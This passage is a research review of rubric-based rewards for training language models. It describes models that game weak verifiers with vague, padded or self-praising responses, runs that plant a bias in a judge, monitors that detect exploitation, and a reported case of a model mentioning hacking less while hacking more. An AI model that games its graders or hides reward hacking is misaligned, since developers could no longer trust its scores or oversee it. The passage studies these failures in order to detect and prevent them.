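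Ren and colleagues conjecture that models learn shortcuts from answer matching, because a guess that might be right always has a higher expected reward than giving up. They call for a controlled training experiment to test this.

The paper's own data give mixed support to the idea that training on answers encourages shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Such large declines would be surprising if more training on answers always meant more shortcuts. But the companies keep most details of their training secret, so the trends can't settle the question.

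In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the one Ren and colleagues want. They described some trains to a model, told it which ones go east, and asked for a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak verifier tests whether the model's rule gives the right direction for each train, so it also accepts a bare list of the eastbound trains. A strict verifier renames the trains before testing, which doesn't affect a real rule but makes a list of names fail.

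The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the verifier. With the weak verifier, the model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then diverged, and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that a weak check can teach a shortcut, although the researchers used one kind of puzzle and one run per verifier. But a list of trains is a wrong answer that the weak verifier accepts, whereas the audit concerns right answers with poor derivations. The remedy was also a better answer check, which didn't require grading the reasoning.

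### Six flaws behind right answers

Yuan and colleagues studied flawed reasoning in 680 solutions to 170 mathematics problems, most of them from competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws, and four people with advanced mathematical training checked the solutions and revised the list, which has six categories.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | Tests a few small numbers and declares that a rule always holds |
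| Harmless error | Loses a minus sign just before taking an absolute value |
| Neglected precondition | Divides by a variable without ruling out zero |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a maximum occurs when all the variables are equal |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets the fraction 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator |
| Miracle step | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73, which is correct |

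The mistakes in the solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 6 would count as a harmless error here, because the category includes pairs of errors that cancel out.

Leading models of 2025 made such mistakes too. One problem was to find how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found one solution by trial, tried some other pairs that failed, and answered that there was only one. The answer is right, since a = 1/2 and b = 1 is the only solution, but proving it requires showing that the left side is larger for every other pair.

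### Answers from memory

In a miracle step, the model seems to get its answer from somewhere other than its working. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the source could be memory by asking the model for the answer directly. Their results suggest that miracle steps are linked to recalled answers, including some the model memorized before reinforcement learning.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. An easy problem or a guessable answer would also make it easier to respond without reasoning.

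Other researchers have found more direct signs of memorization. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B on the MATH problems, compared with about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model used as a baseline. Yuan and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B, and one of their test sets comes from MATH.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested models on incomplete questions. In one setting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 10% of MATH-500 problems from the first 40% of each problem's text and 50.6% from the full text. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, it solved none from the first 40% or 60% of the text and 1 from the first 80%, but even with the full text it solved only 2.

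In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model still correctly answered 6.6% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 on which its reasoning never reached a conclusion. It got none of the 19 such problems from AIME 2025 right, but even at the earlier rate there was a 27% chance of that result.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* identifies layers of Qwen models that appear to switch them from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as memorized if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, and real learning would produce the same pattern.

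### How rubrics become a reward

To train a model against these flaws, Yuan and colleagues needed a grader that could assess a whole solution, so they had Gemini write a 10-point rubric for each problem. They instructed it not to use vague criteria such as "rigor" and to make the rubric fair to any valid method. They also gave it a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square, with 1 point for a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for linking them to the conclusion. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal loses marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

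Gemini then used the rubrics to score solutions by weaker and stronger models. People checked 1,320 of these scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low. The researchers balanced the examples across the scoring scale and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the scores. They then refined the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 minus a tenth of the difference between its score and Gemini's, so a score three points off received 0.7.

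The resulting Rubric Reward Model reads a problem, its rubric and a solution, then writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. Yuan and colleagues compared it with two other ways of finding correct answers with unsound derivations, using the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. The Rubric Reward Model scored 0.69. A general model of the same size, given a list of the six flaws, scored 0.55, and a 7-billion-parameter model that scores individual steps scored 0.38.

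The 0-to-10 score also tracked the quality of the reasoning. Of the right answers that scored 0, 98.2% had unsound reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those that scored 10.

### Training the same model with either reward

Yuan and colleagues used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on the same 9,000 or so problems. One copy learned from answer matching and the other from its rubric score divided by 10. They then tested both on four sets of problems, measuring Pass@N (another name for Pass@K) and Verified Pass@N, which resembles CoT-Pass@K but uses Gemini to judge the reasoning.

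On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% (about 8 of the 30 problems) with the answer reward and 62.6% (about 19) with the rubric reward. The rubric-trained model also scored higher on ordinary Pass@N for every N and every set of problems, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on how Gemini graded the reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

With 1,024 attempts, a small change in reliability can produce a large gap in scores. If all the problems were equally hard, a model that wrote a sound solution 3 times in 10,000 would score about 26%, and one that did so 10 times in 10,000 would score about 64%. Both would be almost equally useless to someone who reads a single solution to each of these problems. The result mainly shows that the model became able to solve more problems at least occasionally.

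The mix of flaws in right answers also changed.

| Flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Harmless error | 67 | 118 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer solutions, which have more places to make a mistake. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. Every two rounds return the point to where it was, so it started at (−7, −1).

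The answer-trained model treated each of the three moves as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It got the right answer because any even number of rounds gives the same point. The rubric-trained model noticed that two rounds cancel out and used this to solve the problem, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking its work. Both solutions count as flawed, even though the rubric-trained model's derivation is valid and the answer-trained model's is not.

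### Gemini as author and judge

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, so its judgments might favor a model trained on its scores. To check this, Yuan and colleagues had people label 859 solutions with right answers from the two trained models. Gemini's judgments matched the human labels about equally often for the rubric-trained model (88.4%) and the answer-trained model (87.9%). Gemini failed to flag only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered unsound, and 8 of those 9 came from the answer-trained model.

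That largely addresses the concern about favoritism, but Gemini graded both models' solutions harshly. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that people accepted, and these mistakes made up about a quarter of its rejections.

The human labels also allow a comparison that doesn't rely on Gemini. People accepted 67% of the rubric-trained model's right answers and 62% of the answer-trained model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rubric-trained model gave right answers on 139 problems and the answer-trained model on 121. The extra problems may have been harder, which would hide some of the improvement. These labels suggest that rubric training produced more sound solutions without clearly reducing the number of unsound ones.

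The drop in miracle steps from 175 to 50 is uncertain for another reason. Yuan and colleagues wanted to study flaws that the reward could address, so they excluded solutions from the flaw counts if Gemini gave them full rubric marks. But the rubric reward trains a model to earn full marks, so flawed solutions that earned them and went uncounted could explain part of the drop.

### Rubric format or a better teacher

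The answer-trained model learned from reference answers, while the rubric-trained model learned indirectly from Gemini, a model far stronger at math. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's skill rather than the rubrics.

Yuan and colleagues reply that scoring against specific criteria is easier than judging a solution unaided, which makes the scores more reliable even when the judge is imperfect. A rubric can also be used with a different judge, and people can read and correct it. They concede that only a controlled comparison could separate the two effects. They estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200 requests per problem, which they could not afford.

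A test that uses fewer resources seems possible. Gemini had already scored whole solutions with the rubrics to create the training data. The researchers could have it score the same solutions again without the rubrics, then train a second scorer on those results.

Gemini may have been wrong about some of the 17.6% of top-scoring right answers it judged unsound, but any that are flawed earn the same reward as a perfect solution, so training doesn't discourage those flaws. If such solutions are easier to write than sound ones, they could become more common. The scorer also stays fixed during training, and Yuan and colleagues warn that it may undervalue new but valid reasoning as the model improves.

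### Comparisons with other problems and models

How much a rubric can help depends partly on how often right answers come from unsound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), also using Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, found almost no mismatch between answers and reasoning on MATH-500. Its explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

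The human labels from Yuan's experiment partly support this. Labelers found flaws in 14% of the solutions that reached right answers on MATH-500, but in 41% on AIME, 45% on the AMC competition and 53% on olympiad problems. Xie and colleagues examined 388 solutions in which an 8-billion-parameter model reached the right answer to a competition problem, and found at least one wrong step in half of them (194).

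Rubric rewards brought smaller gains in Xie's experiments. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single rubric score for each solution averaged 69.0% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 67.3% for the best answer-matching run. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 73.1% and 72.3%. Scoring each step separately raised the smaller model's average to 72.5% and the larger model's to 75.8%.

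On one attempt at each AIME 2025 problem, the smaller model got 12 right answers after training on whole-solution scores, but 2 of those solutions had a wrong step. After training on step scores, it got 14 right answers, all with correct steps. These counts are small, and Xie and colleagues did not check the reasoning of a model trained only on answers.

In physics, partial credit can do worse than answer matching. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training two models, Molmo 2 and Gemma 4, on questions with images. Its rubric gave up to 2 points for the right answer, 1 for the right physical principle, 1 for the right unit and up to 2 for the reasoning. Molmo 2 reached 5.8% accuracy with this rubric and 10.7% with a reward for format and a right answer. The rubric did not improve Gemma 4 either.

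The rubric gave different scores within 89% of Molmo 2's groups of solutions, whereas the correctness score alone would have done so in 28%, so a shortage of training signal doesn't explain the result. But correctness accounted for only about half of the variation in the rubric rewards. Much of the rest came from naming the principle and stating the unit, which a model can learn to do without solving more problems. The rubric also used the same four criteria for every question, while Yuan and colleagues used a separate rubric for each problem.

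## How models exploit rubrics

The physics rubric that failed with Molmo 2 had weak criteria, which even a perfect judge could not have fixed. A model can also get marks it hasn't earned when the judge misapplies a sound criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical questions, and a second copy on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, which determined the whole reward. They ran each training twice, changing only the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, and the strong one was the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

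Three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in the training, then judged the responses against the same criteria. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these judges on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in both subjects.

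### Credit that outside judges reject

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check.

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three outside judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 30%. A credit that only two judges reject doesn't count as exploitation, which keeps the estimate low.

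| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that none of the outside judges considered met. Using a more capable model didn't avoid the problem. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, that share started near 39% and rose about 25 points.

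The starting rate of 39% is plausible even though false acceptances made up only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts, because the untrained model met only about 29% of the criteria by weight. When most criteria are unmet, a verifier has many chances to give credit wrongly and few to give it rightly, so roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits were probably false before training began.

Some of the later rise could also occur because the model runs out of real improvements, which makes false credits a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. But a separate test suggests that the model did get worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

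The strong verifier's 15% to 28% is harder to interpret because the outside judges may be the ones in error when they disagree with it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the three outside judges did, with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100 in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. The difference between the two verifiers is stronger evidence than either figure alone, although the researchers trained only one model in each condition.

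### Three ways to misread a criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that all three outside judges rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size.

One medical criterion shows how they differ. It requires a response to state that during pregnancy, plasma volume grows more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood. The responses in the table are invented examples, and none of them deserves credit for this criterion.

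| Verifier's error | Share of cases | Response that wrongly earns full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume grows more than red cell mass." |
| Treats an implied claim as a stated one | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless." |
| Accepts a related claim or topic | 29.4% | "The heart pumps more blood during pregnancy." |

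The verifier's most common mistake within these groups, at 33% of all cases, was to give full credit when a response met only one of two required conditions. Its instructions told it to refuse credit unless a response met every part of a criterion. Rubric authors can avoid this error by splitting the criterion in two, so that a response that meets one condition earns half the credit.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. However, the same two models described and sorted every mistake, which could make the verifiers look more alike than they are.

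All three errors favor responses that touch on many topics but make few exact claims. A model can learn to exploit this without deliberately deceiving the judge if training reinforces the broad, vague responses that happen to score well.

### What the rubric leaves out

To test whether the rubric itself was at fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to those from the untrained model. The three outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

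The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require correct statements or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

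A yes-or-no criterion for correctness also does little to prevent errors after the first. If a rubric requires that a response contain no false medical statements, the first false statement forfeits the credit and later ones carry no further penalty. The untrained model already failed about 64% of such criteria by weight, so in most cases it could add doubtful claims that might earn more credit without risking any.

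The longer responses contained more errors because they made more claims. For a given question, versions of the model that met more of the "contains something" criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how many of these criteria they met (−0.01). The judges' scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors rather than this share.

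The comparison isn't neutral, because the judges without a rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter response with none. Different instructions might have weakened their preference for the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

The drop in overall quality was also less than half as large with the strong verifier as with the weak one, and in science it shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. Even so, the science model won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

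The untrained model could already write much of what the rubrics required. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the prompt, it scored 0.75 out of 1 in medicine, according to the outside judges. Without the criteria it scored 0.25, and training with the weak verifier never raised this above 0.38. Much of what the model had to learn was evidently which points a grader would look for, rather than medicine.

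### Separate credit for each step

In mathematics, part of the reward can come from the final answer, a safeguard that these open-ended questions lack. But a single score for the whole solution still can't distinguish its good steps from its bad ones. In the sample that Xie and colleagues judged step by step, nearly a fifth of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and half of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A rubric can give a good solution an above-average score despite a wrong answer, but any wrong steps in it get the same score as the correct ones.

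Xie and colleagues changed how reward is assigned to the steps of a solution. GPT-5 wrote their rubrics by comparing right and wrong solutions to each problem. The rubrics have three types of criteria. One type covers the expected reasoning and divides up to 0.8 points among its criteria. Another covers known mistakes and can deduct up to 1 point, and the third awards up to 1 point for unusually good ideas. A judge decides whether the solution meets each criterion and which numbered step the criterion applies to.

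The program adds up the points for each step, then compares them with the points for the step of the same number in other solutions to the problem, using the formula that GRPO applies to whole solutions. The answer gets its own advantage, and each token receives the sum:

advantage of a token = advantage of the final answer + advantage of its step

Suppose the rubric for 3(x − 2) = x + 6 gives 0.4 points for opening the bracket correctly and 0.4 for dividing by the coefficient of x, and deducts 1 point for adding or subtracting the coefficient. The four solutions then earn 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0 on the first step, which become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The last step has the same pattern. No criterion covers collecting terms, so that step gets only the answer's advantage.

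| Solution | Opening the bracket | Collecting terms | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and right | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Sound, with a final slip | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Invalid but right | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Invalid and wrong | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Training no longer reinforces the two mistakes that cancel, but it doesn't discourage them either, because the credit for the right answer offsets the penalty on each bad step. The single rubric score in the original example was stricter and gave every line of that solution −0.69. Step credit is also only as detailed as the rubric, so the student who collects terms correctly and then slips on the same line still gets −1 for that line.

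Comparing steps by number can also lead the program to compare different kinds of work. For example, one solution might expand the bracket in step 1 while another restates the problem.

### Less looping, and a small test of soundness

The researchers mainly compared against Rubrics as Rewards, a method by Gunjal and colleagues that gives the whole solution one score. Both methods used the same rubrics, judge and training problems. The researchers ran each 8-billion-parameter model 32 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and counted a response as looping if it showed any of four signs, such as more than 20 self-correction phrases or a second "Step 1".

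| Model | Responses that loop | Self-corrections per response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| One rubric score per solution | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Separate credit for each step | 26.5% | 14.8 |

In one response, the single-score model corrected itself 34 times over about 31,000 characters without producing an answer. Xie and colleagues consider this reward hacking, because a model can earn rubric points by visibly rechecking its work.

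The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. The untrained model looped more often than either trained model but seldom corrected itself, so its loops must mostly have been repeated text or headings. The table also doesn't include a model trained on answers alone, and such a model might have learned to correct itself just as often. The result does show that, when the rubrics are identical, how the program distributes credit strongly affects how much a model repeats itself.

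On a single attempt at each AIME problem, the share of wholly sound solutions also rose, from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30), but with so few solutions the difference could easily be due to chance. The accuracy results are based on more data. On olympiad problems, the step-credit model led by 0.7 points on the easiest fifth and 13.4 points on the hardest fifth, where its responses were also about 40% shorter.

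A model can still raise its total by gaming the rubric when the answer's advantage is kept separate, because the step advantage is part of the total and a step that wins undeserved points still becomes more likely. Xie and colleagues argue that the separation prevents this, but in their own tests, merging the two scores lowered average accuracy only from 72.5% to 72.1%.

Comparing steps across solutions mattered far more. Without it, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the model learned to put its whole solution under "Step 1". That one step could then earn every point in the rubric, including points that all the solutions earned, which count for nothing when steps are compared.

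A weak judge did less harm here than in medicine. When Xie and colleagues replaced their usual judge with one that had only 4 billion parameters, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 71.0%, still above the 69.0% for a single rubric score. The answer check probably helps, since a model can't pass it by writing what the judge scores highly.

In programming, where the basic reward comes from running tests, rubrics added little. A single rubric score did better than tests alone on one of four benchmarks, matched them on another and did worse on two. Step credit did 0.2 to 1.5 points better than the single score.

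### Planting a bias in the judge

In these studies, nobody knew in advance which weaknesses a model would find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) removed that uncertainty by adding a known bias to the reward in a test environment called CHERRL.

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature

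A poor response that scores 0.4 on the rubric but praises itself would then earn 0.9, more than a good response with a score of 0.7. The program records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the total starts to rise without an increase in the rubric score.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, with four features for each. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step by which both the gap between the two scores and the use of the feature had become large.

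| Rewarded feature | Task | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Health | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| A particular format | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses. Features that were more common in successful responses tended to spread early, presumably because ordinary training reinforced them along with the good work. Wang and colleagues suspect the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the two runs without exploitation. Rarity might also explain some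 of the delays in the table, but six runs are too few to separate its effect from that of the feature's association with success.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40 points within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked for it, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

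Exploiting the rubric could severely damage performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. However, some exploiting models scored no worse on Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses a language model as judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge may also reward the same features, in which case testing a trained model with a similar judge could hide the problem.

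### Warning signs during training

The training reward keeps rising after exploitation begins, so it is a poor way to tell when exploitation started. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-verifier runs, the reward was highest at or near the last check, long after the outside judges' scores had peaked.

The paper proposes a warning sign of rubric exploitation that needs no outside judge. The researchers show the model the rubric, have it write ten responses to a question, and measure the probability the same model assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. If training is teaching the model to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities should move closer together. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the outside judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify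 which criteria the model is exploiting.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent that compares early and late responses in the training logs to find patterns that become more common. It saw only the tasks, rubrics, responses and total scores. With the best language model, its estimate of when exploitation began was off from the reference point by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each response by itself, missed three of the six cases. A polite closing phrase, for example, looks suspicious only when it appears in nearly all responses. Each of the six runs contained only one planted bias, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle several biases at once.

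### Repairing rubrics before training

Most of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rewarded content, so an obvious fix is to add penalties for errors and shortcuts. But training that puts pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run of this kind. In that run, the model mentioned hacking less often while its solutions showed more signs of it.

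Rubric writers also have to think of the faults they want to penalize. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that automates the search for these faults. In the paper's example, a rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia still gets full marks.

RubricArmor looks for such responses before training starts:

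1. One model writes a deliberately flawed response that should satisfy the current rubric.
2. The verifier grades it. The attack continues only if the response gets full marks.
3. A separate judge, working without the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. Another model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
5. The program keeps the revision if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work.

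The cycle runs up to seven times. Each criterion must cover only one requirement, which should also reduce the errors that verifiers make with compound criteria.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics from a single request to a language model gave the better response the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor depended on having flawed responses written out, and its accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws. The repaired rubrics were barely longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests, so the improvement came mainly from better wording.

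They then trained three models with rubrics from each method. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the best rival method won slightly more often on AlpacaEval, a general test of responses, at 40.0% against 39.6%. After a correction for length, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9%, which suggests that the rival gained more from longer responses. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they didn't track exploitation during training.

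The repaired rubric also stays fixed once training begins, as did the Rubric Reward Model that Yuan and colleagues trained for mathematics. The repairs cover only the flaws that an attacking model finds in seven rounds, but a model in training produces many thousands of responses and learns from every one that wrongly earns credit.

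## When partial credit stops a model short of full solutions

Partial credit can hold a model back even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a model often writes half-right solutions and very rarely writes fully right ones. Correctly giving half marks to the half-right solutions may make them so common that the model almost stops writing the full solutions it needs to learn from. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this can delay training for an arbitrarily long time.

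### Probability times advantage

A language model in effect gives every possible output a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, train the model by raising and lowering these scores. In the simplest version of the Princeton group's analysis, each output's score changes at this rate:

push = probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

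The bracketed part is the advantage without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, since that division would scale every push equally. The probability matters because a model learns from what it writes, so an output that is fifty times as common gets fifty times as many updates.

Suppose a model fails with probability 0.49, gets halfway with probability 0.50 and solves the problem with probability 0.01.

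| Solution | Probability | Push with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 | Push with all-or-nothing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.49 | −0.127 | −0.0049 |
| Half right | 0.50 | +0.12 | −0.005 |
| Fully right | 0.01 | +0.0074 | +0.0099 |

With partial credit, the average reward is 0.26. A fully right solution scores 0.74 above that average and a half-right one only 0.24 above it, but half-right solutions are so much more common that together they are reinforced sixteen times as strongly. With all-or-nothing rewards, the average is 0.01 and only fully right solutions are reinforced.

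A solution can lose share despite a positive push, because the shares must add up to one. Once half-right solutions make up 60% of the total and failures 39%, the fully right solution still has a push of +0.0069, but its share is shrinking because the half-right solutions are gaining much faster.

Lowering the half mark doesn't easily fix this. A half-right solution gets a positive push whenever its reward is above the average, which is 0.02 in this example. Cutting the half mark from 0.5 to 0.25 still leaves its push more than six times as strong as the full solution's.

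### What the theorem proves

The theorem compares two training runs that start from the same model. One uses the true rewards, while the other wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest possible reward. The run with the true rewards can take arbitrarily longer to learn the best output if that output is rare enough at the start. Under the true rewards, the model first concentrates on the mediocre output, which makes the best one even rarer. Learning then nearly stops, because a model that almost always writes the same output gets almost the same reward each time. Shang and colleagues therefore call the wrong reward a beneficial error.

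The guarantee is weaker in relative terms. If p is the best output's starting probability, training with the true rewards takes time at least proportional to 1/p^(14/13), while training with the wrong reward takes time at most proportional to 1/p. Making the best output a thousand times rarer at the start therefore multiplies the ratio of these bounds by only about 1.7, though the real ratio could grow faster.

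The proof also simplifies training in three ways:

- There is only one prompt. Real training mixes thousands of problems, and learning on one can help or hurt another.
- The gradients are exact, as if the model could try every possible output at each step. In the example above, a real group of sixteen solutions has only a 15% chance of including a fully right one. All-or-nothing rewards would teach nothing from the other 85% of groups.
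- Each output's score moves independently. In a real model, making one solution more likely also changes the chances of similar ones.

Shang and colleagues then relax the last assumption. If the mediocre and best outputs have similar features, a model drawn to the mediocre one may still reach the best one. If their features are opposed, the delay gets worse and the model may never reach the best output. A solution that only needs one more line presumably resembles the full solution, but a shortcut that doesn't lead to a solution may not.

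### Two constraints on one response

The researchers then tested the idea on three real models. They took 4,000 ordinary requests and added the same two constraints to each, such as "start with a verb". One reward gave half a mark for each constraint the response met. The other gave a full mark for meeting both and nothing otherwise. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 32 to 96 responses to each request.

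For each model, they report one pair of constraints with clearly different starting success rates and one pair with similar rates. They plot these rates but don't list the numbers.

| Model | Easier constraint | Harder constraint | Pair with similar starting rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Start with a verb | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Include exactly 13 numbers; put each word on a new line |
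| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Use at least five pronouns | Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | Start with a verb; use at least five pronouns |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | Use at least five pronouns | Make each sentence exactly five words longer than the one before | Nest quotations three deep; use no word more than ten times |

When the models initially met one constraint more often than the other, half credit led them to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing credit could teach them both. Both rewards tended to work well when the initial success rates were similar.

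All-or-nothing grading was unreliable, though. Qwen3 learned both constraints in the unequal pair in only about half the runs, and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether enough fully correct responses happened to appear, and it varied even between runs with the same random seed. Three such runs would give a developer about a seven in eight chance of at least one success, but a developer with the budget for only one may prefer a model that reliably learns half the task.

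The damage from partial credit probably occurs early in training. Once every response meets the easier constraint, the only possible rewards are 0.5 and 1, and GRPO turns these into the same advantages as 0 and 1. Partial credit is then equivalent to all-or-nothing grading, so a model that stays stuck must be writing too few fully correct responses to learn from.

In two other pairs, Qwen3 also met one constraint far more often than the other at the start, but it learned both at a similar pace with half marks. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for an opening verb and the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. All-or-nothing marks worked for the first pair but failed for the second, as they often do when the chance of meeting both constraints starts near zero. Unequal starting rates therefore suggest a risk of stalling but don't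 reliably predict it. The researchers tried several pairs and chose representative ones to report, so the results don't show how common stalling is.

### When full solutions never appear

All-or-nothing rewards can't help a model that never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created such a case from Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and new puzzles to solve in it, so no model could have seen either. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

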